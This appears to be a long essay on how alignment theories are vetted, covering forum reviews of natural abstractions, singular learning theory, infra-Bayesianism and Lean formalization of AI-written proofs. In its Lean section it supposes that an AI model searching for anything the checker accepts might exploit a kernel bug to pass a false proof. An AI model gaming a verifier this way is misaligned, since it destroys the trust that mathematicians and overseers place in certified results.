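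In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Field's sample is small, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The answers also predate the AI advances of 2026, and Field warns that results in this area go out of date quickly.

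### Cost, credit or a considered judgement?

The effort of reviewing MIRI's mathematical work explains much of why few outside academics judged it. Open Philanthropy got two outside reviews for most of the papers but only one for the paper on self-reference, because it struggled to find anyone else with the right background. Even after the reviews, its staff were not confident that they fully understood the research. An academic without a commission would have had to do the same reading unpaid, with no obvious use for the result.

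Philosophers' lack of interest in functional decision theory is the clearest case of a considered judgement. Those who published their reasons had read the theory and found specific faults in it. They are few, and others may have rejected the theory after hearing their verdict, but the objections are public and anyone can check them. The effort of learning the theory is a poor explanation for the lack of interest, because decision theorists had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for decades and could learn the new theory in an afternoon or two.

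Credit matters more for arguments made on forums. An economist who noticed the mistake about coherence theorems in 2015 could hardly have built a paper around correcting blog posts. Thornley wrote his post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, so he was paid to examine such arguments. He could then use the criticism as the starting point for his own theory. MacAskill wrote his critique after Carl Shulman suggested a quick approach, and he warned readers that the critique was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was unlikely to answer comments.

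Academics may also have risked their reputations by engaging. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and had made some reluctant to work on it because they feared being associated with MIRI. It gave no figures, but a young computer scientist in 2016 could reasonably have decided that reviewing MIRI's papers in public would hurt their career. The stigma has probably faded now that large AI companies employ alignment researchers.

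Machine-learning researchers are harder to classify. Most of those in Field's survey knew too little about instrumental convergence to have judged it in detail, but some gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." People who work by experiment may be screening these arguments by their methods, as Aaronson does with proofs. Screening out arguments that lack experiments is reasonable in machine learning, where such theories have often failed, but it will also exclude correct arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

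Nearly all the outsiders who examined these theories closely and in public already had some connection to the people who proposed them. Schwarz admired many of Yudkowsky's blog posts. MacAskill helped found the effective altruism movement, which Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of. Thornley had his fellowship, and the reviewer who changed Open Philanthropy's mind about logical induction was already interested in AI safety. These connections made the theories easier for them to find and understand, and gave them a reason to care whether the theories were right. Three of the four were still critics, so the connections evidently did not make them lenient.

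## How alignment researchers check one another's theories

Few alignment theories get an outside review, so other alignment researchers do most of the checking, and few of them work on any one theory. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the theory of that name, which is one of the better-known alignment theories.

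### Forums, bounties and a planned journal

The team behind the Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have founded a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Review on the forum is faster, because a reader who finds a mistake can post it under the argument the same day. Whether it is more comprehensive depends on the post, since readers choose what to read and can upvote an argument they have only skimmed.

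LessWrong also holds a review at the end of each year, in which members discuss and vote on posts from the year before. The site features the top fifty or so. The delay gives people time to find out which ideas they still use. The review rewards posts that have stayed useful, so a clear explanation of a doubtful theory can do well.

Some authors offer bounties, ranging from $500 for settling one conjecture to a prize of at least $50,000 that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy announced in 2022 for the best contribution to her research programme. Both were for new results, not for confirming old ones.

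Funders occasionally commission reviews, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI's papers, but more often somebody volunteers, and volunteers get busy. Nate Soares of MIRI studied the work of the independent researcher John Wentworth in 2022 and hoped to review it properly. In 2023 he published what he called a "half-assed review" because he wasn't getting the better one written. He said he found Wentworth's technical ideas oversold whenever he looked closely.

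A group of researchers is setting up an academic journal, *Alignment*, partly because of these problems. *An Alignment Journal* says that feedback on forums is extremely uneven, that only the most popular work gets deep expert review, and that experts generally get no reward for the time they spend. According to *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, the group plans to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write an abstract that puts the paper in context. Reviewers would then get some public credit even for reviewing a paper that has no errors.

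The journal will favour theory at first, but Jess Riedel, a physicist helping to organise it, worries that seeming even slightly unrigorous could hurt a new journal in a field with disputed boundaries. For each type of work, he asks whether reviewers could improve it. Philosophical arguments about advanced AI may therefore be harder to publish there than theorems, although the coherence-theorem dispute suggests that such arguments need checking at least as much.

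### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world can be summarised well, and that many different minds will learn roughly the same summaries. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains it with a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, nobody can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, volume and number of molecules. The same limit applies to people, aliens and superintelligences, so any of them trying to predict the gas should end up with the same few quantities.

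If the hypothesis holds for more complicated things, an AI system might have concepts that correspond to human ones. Wentworth hopes to find such concepts inside a trained system, pick one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's planning towards it.

One of his early results, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the children's game in which a message changes as it passes along a line of players. If each stage of a process depends only on the stage before, the information that later stages carry about the first can never increase, so it must eventually level off. After that, the remaining information passes from each stage to the next with almost no loss. A signal that loses a tenth of its strength at every step has about half a per cent left after 50 steps, so the information that reaches distant parts of the world is mostly about quantities the process conserves, like the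 energy of the gas.

### The 2023 review

More than three years after Wentworth began his work on natural abstractions, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published a long review of it. One of them later explained that many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions and that some overestimated the progress so far.

Chan, Lang and their co-author first had to work out what Wentworth was claiming. He had spread the theory over many posts and stated most of the definitions and proofs informally, so a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. The three split the hypothesis into separate claims and met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him. Chan formally proved the Telephone Theorem, and Lang a theorem about systems that have small summaries.

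The proofs were correct, but they covered less than readers might have thought. The theorems described infinite limits, whereas people and AI systems use abstractions in finite situations. Several main claims had no supporting theorem. Nobody had run a major experiment either, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly a claim about the physical world.

Another objection was that the definitions depend on how one describes a system. Wentworth looked for information that many variables carry at once. If the variables are the positions of a thousand particles, one can leave out any single particle and still estimate their centre of mass. But a physicist might equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Then only one variable carries that information, and the centre of mass no longer looks like a natural abstraction.

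Wentworth agreed with much of this. He fully accepted the point about infinite limits, and said he had been overexcited when he made one of the unsupported claims. He thought the choice of variables mattered less, because physical influences are local, which makes some descriptions much more reasonable than others. Jenner was not convinced, because descriptions by centre of mass seem perfectly reasonable.

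Wentworth and Jenner disagreed most about precision. Wentworth said academic incentives push people to make their work defensible, often by adding formal details that don't fit the problem. He was trying to find the right ideas quickly and saw little value in helping others find mistakes in parts he already expected to replace. Jenner thought more precision would help him find true results faster, and guessed that Wentworth's style of argument would work for very few people in the long run.

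Wentworth's position is reasonable for someone working alone, but it makes vetting hard. A critic who spends a month on a proof may learn that the author had already abandoned that version. Wentworth's position also creates research debt, some of which Jenner, Lang and Chan had just cleared for him.

The review became a standard introduction to the subject. One reader said it was the first single post they could share to explain the hypothesis. Looking back, one of the reviewers still stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the post had been useful, because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then. He also regretted listing so many specific faults without making it clear enough that he was far less optimistic than Wentworth about the whole programme.

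### Natural latents

Meanwhile, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had found a way to avoid the infinite limits. At the end of 2023, their post *Natural Latents* presented a new framework that handles approximation well, which they described as a major missing piece. Wentworth had been working on the problem before the review came out, so the advance can't be credited entirely to the reviewers.

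A latent is something that a mind infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent is natural with respect to two observable parts of the world, X and Y, if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that someone who knows the latent can learn nothing more about Y by looking at X. The second, redundancy, is that X alone and Y alone each give as much information about the latent as X and Y together.

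Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in a paper also called *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure of translating another's concepts into its own. Suppose the first agent has a latent L that anyone can compute from X alone or from Y alone. The second agent has a different latent, M, and we know only that X and Y are independent given M. Then M must determine L. Once M is fixed, anything computed from X is independent of anything computed from Y. Since L can be computed from either one, it is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it cannot vary.

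The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. If H(L|M) is the uncertainty about L that remains once M is known, and I(X;Y|M) is the information that X and Y still share, then

H(L|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(L|X) + H(L|Y)

The three errors on the right add up, so if each is 0.01 bits, someone who knows M is uncertain about L by at most 0.03 bits.

A reader soon wrote a short proof of this theorem in terms of information theory. In *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, he says he developed it as an exercise to help him understand the paper, but it also served as an independent check.

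### The error in the resampling argument

The theorem above needs a latent that X and Y determine almost exactly, which Wentworth and Lorell call a deterministic natural latent. Their original, stochastic definition also allowed latents with some randomness of their own. For example, if you add the result of an unrelated coin toss to a latent that meets the original conditions, the combined latent still meets them, even though nobody can work out the coin toss from X or Y.

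In this example, one can discard the coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one with errors at most a fixed number of times larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. Nobody claimed the prize, and after about four months of work, they posted their own proof in August as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject.

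Readers congratulated the researchers. One posted a helpful summary for a friend but said they had read only the recap of the problem. At least one other reader had tried to simplify part of the proof.

The proof relied on an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In it, Wentworth and Lorell started with a latent that meets both redundancy conditions to within a small error ε, and replaced it with a new one drawn at random using only the value of Y. By construction, once Y is known, X gives no further information about the new latent. They claimed that the other redundancy condition would still hold, with an error of at most 9ε.

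They first scaled down all the errors together, so that they only had to consider very small ones. For small errors, they replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with the square of an ordinary distance. Finally, they got from one distribution to the other in three moves, each with a length of at most about √ε. The total distance is therefore at most about 3√ε, and its square is at most about 9ε.

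Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the second step fails. The replacement is accurate only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome, and scaling the probabilities down does not change that ratio. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.04, dividing both by 1,000 makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 4.

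They also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with an error more than ten times as large as the originals. Wentworth and Lorell first thought that the step might survive with more careful accounting, but they accepted the objection after examining the code. Within days the two pairs had examples in which the error was arbitrarily many times larger, so no number could replace the 9 in the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell posted a running account of the exchange and wrote that they were more than 80 per cent sure the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

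Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, explain how they came to check a proof by Wentworth and Lorell. They had started a project with Dovetail, a small research group, to get some experience with this kind of proof, and had planned to try for the bounty. After Wentworth and Lorell published first, Harwood and Gillen decided to study that proof and improve its numbers instead. They took about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to be sure of it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for Harwood's share of the work.

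Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests, but attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen at first suspected the same of his and spent a full day looking for the bug. He and Harwood then ruled out rounding errors by repeating the calculation with software that could carry as many decimal places as they needed.

The two then spent months, part-time, trying to prove the conjecture another way. They found strong numerical evidence for it. In their tests, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. One of their strategies was to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the best of three simple ones, which ignore X and Y, copy X, or copy Y. A commenter pointed out why this fails in general. If X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise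 unrelated, the shared half is a perfect natural latent, with no error, but each of the three simple latents has an error of k bits. Forum review worked very well here, because the commenter needed only a few lines to explain the problem and the two agreed at once.

Lorell posted a new proof in August 2026, after spending about a month getting AI models to write one in Lean. It establishes the conjecture with errors at most 1,771 times larger, whereas he and Wentworth had once thought they had a single-digit multiple. Lorell said he had not gone through the proof's internal steps very carefully. Other people on the forum soon reduced the multiple to below 7 and found an example showing that it cannot be as low as 2.

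None of this settles whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Readers have checked the theorems much more closely than the claim that they describe the concepts a powerful AI system would use. One critic of *The Plan* called the theory overly simple and probably useless, but admitted they had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024. In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but says that he and Lorell have mostly moved on to looking for the next one.

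### Singular learning theory

Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics of singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory well before alignment researchers took an interest. It describes statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same result. The mathematician Daniel Murfet and others brought it into alignment, hoping it could explain what networks learn and when their internal structure changes. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the need for such a theory to the need for a science of steam engines to prevent disasters.

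Watanabe's central formula concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs up every possible setting of the parameters. Given n data points, it favours the region that makes

nL + λ log n

as small as possible. L is the average error on the data. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and is low when a large share of the nearby settings do almost equally well. Suppose that a simple solution has a λ of 2, and a complex one has a λ of 3 but an average error that is lower by 0.01. With 100 data points the learner prefers the simple solution by about 37 to 1. With 1,000 it prefers the complex one by about 22 to 1.

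Joar Skalse attended a workshop on singular learning theory in June 2023 and that November published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which he had meant to write for almost six months. He had earlier worked on a different explanation of why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen. In the piece, he argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain generalisation at all.

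In an invented example, one learner fits straight lines of the form y = a + u³x by adjusting a and u. Whenever u is between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope is within 0.001 of zero, so a large share of the possible settings give an almost flat line, and the learner favours flat lines. Another learner uses y = u³ + bx and, for the same reason, favours lines through the origin. Watanabe's theory accounts for both preferences, but which learner generalises better depends on which lines occur in the world.

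Skalse's own example was a learner with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials of degree four. One respondent questioned whether it was clear which functions the theory would count as simple in that case. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, partly agreed with the criticism. He saw a gap between what people want to know about neural networks and what the theory currently covers, and suggested that Skalse state it at the start, perhaps in a table. But he thought Skalse's preferred alternative could be part of the same theory, and saw no reason people could not study how the two are related.

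Later critics were more concerned with the ideal learner. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula is exact with unlimited data but can be very inaccurate for a large network with a realistic amount. In a comment on *The Plan*, another researcher objected that real training doesn't compare every possible setting. It moves in small steps from its starting point, so it can reach a complicated solution only if the parts are useful along the way. He roughly estimated that the time needed to find a 1,000-part solution grows exponentially with the size of the largest part that training has to find all at once. He still thought the theory was a good tutorial for a more realistic one.

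Experiments have since shown that the learning coefficient is useful for studying real networks. In 2025 Liam Carroll, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues trained small networks, similar in design to language models, to solve regression problems from examples. Some first learned a general method and later switched to one that suited only the problems in their training data. The estimated λ rose as they specialised. This is the same trade-off between error and complexity as in the example above, even though the networks were not ideal Bayesian learners.

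In 2026 George Wang and Murfet trained networks to recognise balanced brackets, a task for which several algorithms fit the training data perfectly. They could influence which algorithm a network learned by adjusting the training data according to its effect on λ. This partly answers the doubts about real training, but it doesn't answer Skalse's objection, because the experimenters already knew which algorithm would generalise in the way they wanted. People developing the theory ran both experiments, and they used networks far smaller than commercial ones.

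### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism on the Alignment Forum in 2020. It addresses a basic weakness of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, and the world may contain other agents just as complicated, so the agent cannot hold a complete description of everything that might be true.

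An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of an environment. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit might be 0 while a process too complex to model determines the rest. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit, but an infra-Bayesian one can consist of all the probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0, without constraining the others. The agent then chooses the course of action whose worst-case result across these distributions is best, so it will bet heavily on the even-numbered bits and avoid depending on the odd-numbered ones.

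The idea is fairly simple, and economists and statisticians had already used sets of probabilities in similar ways. The full framework is much harder. The first posts built it from measure theory and functional analysis, with the proofs in separate posts, and few alignment researchers had the background to follow them.

Several people tried to make the theory easier to learn. Adam Shimi published a long explanation in early 2021, and Kosoy gave an interview about the theory to the podcast AXRP that March. Jan Kirchner wrote an elementary introduction in 2022. The same year, Appel, Jack Parker and Connall Garrod published a set of exercises, and in 2025 Brittany Gelb began a new series that starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. These help people learn the theory, but they have not led to a public review comparable to the one Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote.

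The framework got formal review when its inventors turned part of it into a paper for another audience. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* appeared in 2025 at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for mathematical work on machine learning. They consider an agent that chooses repeatedly. Each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to each choice, and an opponent may pick any distribution in that set. Appel and Kosoy bound the agent's regret, which is roughly how much worse it does than if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

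Specialists in learning theory already study problems like this, so they could judge the paper without reading the forum posts. They did not need to decide whether infra-Bayesianism helps with alignment, so the paper's acceptance at the conference is no evidence that it does. The review also did not cover the more ambitious parts of the theory, such as its account of how an agent should reason about being a physical object in its own world.

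### Do researchers check what they want to use?

Alignment researchers may check a theory mainly when they want to use it. If so, a theory without users would go unchecked, and one that became popular would get more scrutiny.

Wentworth and Lorell are the best evidence for this, because they needed the conjecture and spent four months on it. But needing the result did not make them check it well. They dismissed warning signs in the numerical results and planned to build on the proof. The researcher who objected that real training moves in small steps fits the claim better. He wanted an accurate picture of how networks learn, and he worked out in some detail where the existing theory fell short.

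Most of the other checkers had different reasons. Harwood and Gillen wanted practice and were improving a number. The reader who reproved the translation theorem wanted to understand it. Jenner and his colleagues thought newcomers were too optimistic, and Skalse preferred another explanation. One of the people who worked on the conjecture in 2026 said it was simply a fun challenge and he didn't think it was particularly important to the wider theory. He had also spent more of an AI system's time on it than his own.

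Wanting to learn a framework seems to explain more of the careful checking than wanting to use it does, at least for proofs. Someone who is already studying a framework has committed to most of the work, so going through one proof line by line adds little. The same few people also turn up repeatedly. In *Condensation* (November 2026), Harwood began a close reading of a related theory by Sam Eisenstat because he and several people he had spoken to found the original paper hard. At least four other explanatory posts on the theory already existed, and Gillen had helped write one of them.

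Funders can therefore get more checking inexpensively by paying people to learn a theory and asking them to rework its main proofs as they go. This approach is less promising for testing whether a theory applies to real AI systems. A student with a computer can find a false step in 20 hours, but no comparable exercise would show whether an advanced system will share human concepts.

The evidence comes from theories that attracted at least some readers. A theory that nobody examined would leave little more than a post with some votes and no substantial comments, so the share of alignment theories that anyone checks is probably lower than these cases suggest.

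## When a computer can check the proof

Readers could rely on David Lorell's new proof about natural latents, even though he had not studied every step himself, because a computer had checked it in Lean. Formalization means rewriting a proof in a language like Lean so that a computer can check it. Once a proof is formalized, the time needed to check it no longer depends on how long a person would take to learn the argument.

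### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which specifies what kind of object something is, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one writes a function that swaps the two halves of a pair. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that the function returns an object of the right type. The proof of a research theorem may need millions of steps, and the kernel checks each one mechanically.

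Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, applies the same rules to an unknown author's proof as to a Fields medallist's. People usually give Lean short commands and leave other parts of the software, or an AI model, to find the detailed steps. If those steps are wrong, the kernel rejects them.

Most proofs in Lean build on a shared library called mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Someone who needs a standard inequality can cite the library's version instead of proving it again.

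Hales also discusses whether Lean's logical foundations are sound. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory after discovering in 1901 that a careless notion of sets leads to contradictions. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. So if Lean's logic contained a contradiction, a modest extension of ordinary set theory probably would too.

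A more practical worry is that the kernel is software and can have bugs, one of which was found in the summer of 2026. A kernel bug could let a false proof through. The usual precaution is to run the proof through a second, independently written kernel, since a false proof would then have to get past both. A second check matters more now that AI models write proofs. A person trying to prove something is unlikely to stumble on a kernel bug, but a model that searches for anything Lean will accept might find one.

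### What Lean cannot check

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A formalizer could easily misstate Zhang's theorem about prime numbers, for example. Zhang proved that there is a number H such that, however large N is, some two primes beyond N differ by at most H. A formalizer might instead write that for every N there is a number H such that some two primes beyond N differ by at most H. This sounds almost the same, but it is trivial, because one can take any two primes beyond N and let H be their difference. Lean would accept a short proof of it.

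Lean's conventions can cause similar accidents. When it subtracts whole numbers, it gives 0 if the true answer is negative, so 7 − 11 is 0. If the formalizer forgot to require that q be larger than p, it would be easy to "prove" that infinitely many pairs of primes satisfy q − p ≤ 0.

The definitions behind a statement need the same care. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so a reader can check the formal version in a minute. A theorem in modern geometry may depend on a long chain of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong. Mathlib's definitions are fairly safe because hundreds of people use them and would notice if they gave odd results, but definitions that an AI model has just written for one project haven't been tested in this way.

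To limit the risk, checkers put the intended statement in a short separate file. A program called comparator then checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the short file, but not the long proof.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or who deserves credit for it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which its model had formalized in full. Experts then went through the nearly 250-page paper, and Scientific American reported their complaint that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

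### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales, who once wondered whether he could safely cite Almgren's 1,728-page proof, has also had trouble getting others to certify his own. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and a huge quantity of computer calculations.

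The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent and had already started a project to formalize the proof, using two older proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. Hardly any other contested proof could have justified so much labour. Formalization could settle a famous case after ordinary refereeing had failed, but it took too much work to help decide which of a hundred preprints to believe.

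### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked others to formalize one of his own theorems because he suspected nobody else had checked it. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, a new framework for applying algebra to spaces with a notion of closeness, such as the real numbers. The theorem was about what they called liquid vector spaces, and much of what they hoped to do with the real numbers depended on it.

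Scholze explained on Buzzard's blog that he had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof. He thought nobody had dared to look at the details, and he still had some small doubts. Like Voevodsky, he was a Fields medallist whose readers were inclined to believe him, but Scholze noticed the danger early and said so publicly.

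Johan Commelin led a team that took up the challenge in Lean, and Adam Topaz later became co-leader. They had checked the most difficult part by the end of May 2021 and finished in July 2022. Scholze answered their questions during the work, and Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace one of the heavier tools in the original argument. Scholze said the process had taught him what really makes the proof work.

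Unlike the study groups, the team was doing something new in formalization, so its members could get credit for reading the proof even if the theorem turned out to be right, as everyone expected. But the work still took many people a year and a half, even with the author on hand to help.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

AI has since removed most of that labour. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, with people helping whenever the system got stuck. By March 2026 it had formalized the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, which is related to Kepler's problem. On 4 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

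Anthropic's first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. Dozens of agents could then each work on one statement at a time. Peng gave only occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to do next. The finished proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. It follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in mathlib.

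The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib when Kevin Buzzard checked it on a machine with 96 processor cores. He wrote on his blog, Xena, that mathematicians had learned essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the achievement, because he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the proof and most number theorists were completely sure. He was excited about what would come next, because many papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts", and a computer would show exactly what each of them assumes. He also expected refereeing to become far less painful.

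After a prize of 100,000 marks for proving the theorem was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year, and mathematicians in Göttingen had to read them. The mathematician Edmund Landau is said to have kept printed cards with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, which he gave his students to fill in. If the rules had required a Lean file, a computer could have rejected all 621 proofs and saved the mathematicians this work.

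### The Riemann hypothesis

A check two months later mattered most because this time nobody knew beforehand whether the claim was right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

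Earlier claims about this problem, such as de Branges's, had a very poor record. Suppose, as in the earlier base-rate example, that a claim to have solved a famous problem has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Three ordinary screening signals, each 90 per cent accurate, raised that chance to 88 per cent. If a careful Lean check lets through one wrong claim in 100,000, which is only a guess, passing that check alone raises the chance from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and nobody has to consider who the author is or whether the methods look strong enough.

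Readers still had to check the statement, but it is short. The zeta function takes a complex number s and gives another. The Riemann hypothesis is that whenever the function's value is 0, s either is a negative even number or has real part ½. Mathlib had included a definition of the function and a statement of the hypothesis for years.

The quick verdict was valuable to people who did not plan to read the proof. Number theorists have written many papers that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the conclusions of those papers became theorems almost immediately. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, and many other papers depend on that result. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported computer checks that confirmed both results.

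Nobody can study 17 million lines, but on 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. Line counts are therefore a poor guide to how difficult a proof is, because they depend heavily on how much effort somebody has put into tidying it up.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month and a half before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a much larger body of work that had been checked much less. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems in a public online repository. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the manuscripts came from an unreleased model and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

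Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's own count, about 42 per cent of the main results came with a formalization. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure, with Lean code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or about a third. By either count, most results had no formalization, whereas in August OpenAI had formalized all ten of its results.

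Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one manuscript contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and that two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day and revised another 14. It said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), thezvi noted that the withdrawn papers came from a group of manuscripts without Lean proofs.

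These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4 per cent of the total, and some of the 14 revisions were minor, such as fixing an outdated citation. But these problems came to light in a day, so the true error rate among the unformalized papers is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

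Even the formalized results needed some human checking. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking about 150 statements, often in very different specialities, is a sizeable job, though far smaller than reading the proofs.

### Choosing what to read

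Finding the relevant papers took effort. OpenAI published a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He warned that the community would need time to accept the results.

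So he began by looking for results in his own area, as mathematicians usually do. Others judged the papers by their writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more favourable, and noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

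Screening by style is riskier for papers written by AI models than for papers written by people. A person's muddled paper often reflects muddled thinking, but an AI model can find a correct proof and explain it terribly, or write a polished paper around a wrong argument. Bauerschmidt would have deleted papers because of their style, which has little to do with whether they are right. People treated Heegner in roughly the same way.

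A Lean certificate is a better signal, and Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the formalized results first. This would have helped readers who want new ideas. In the threshold model, working through a right claim is worth 30 months to the reader and refuting a wrong one is worth 6. If a paper takes 24 months to learn and is certain to be right, the reader gains six months. If it has only an 80 per cent chance of being right, the average gain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 6 − 24, or 1.2 months. Readers with a choice will therefore go to the certified results, and fewer will work through the unformalized ones, which most need a human checker.

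Importance was another basis for choosing which results to check, but it could mislead. The most celebrated result in the release was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which showed that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip. A person had edited that paper to make it easier to read, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis, which implies the same result. A mathematician who had set aside the autumn to check the October paper would have lost the main reason for doing so before finishing, though the method might still be worth learning.

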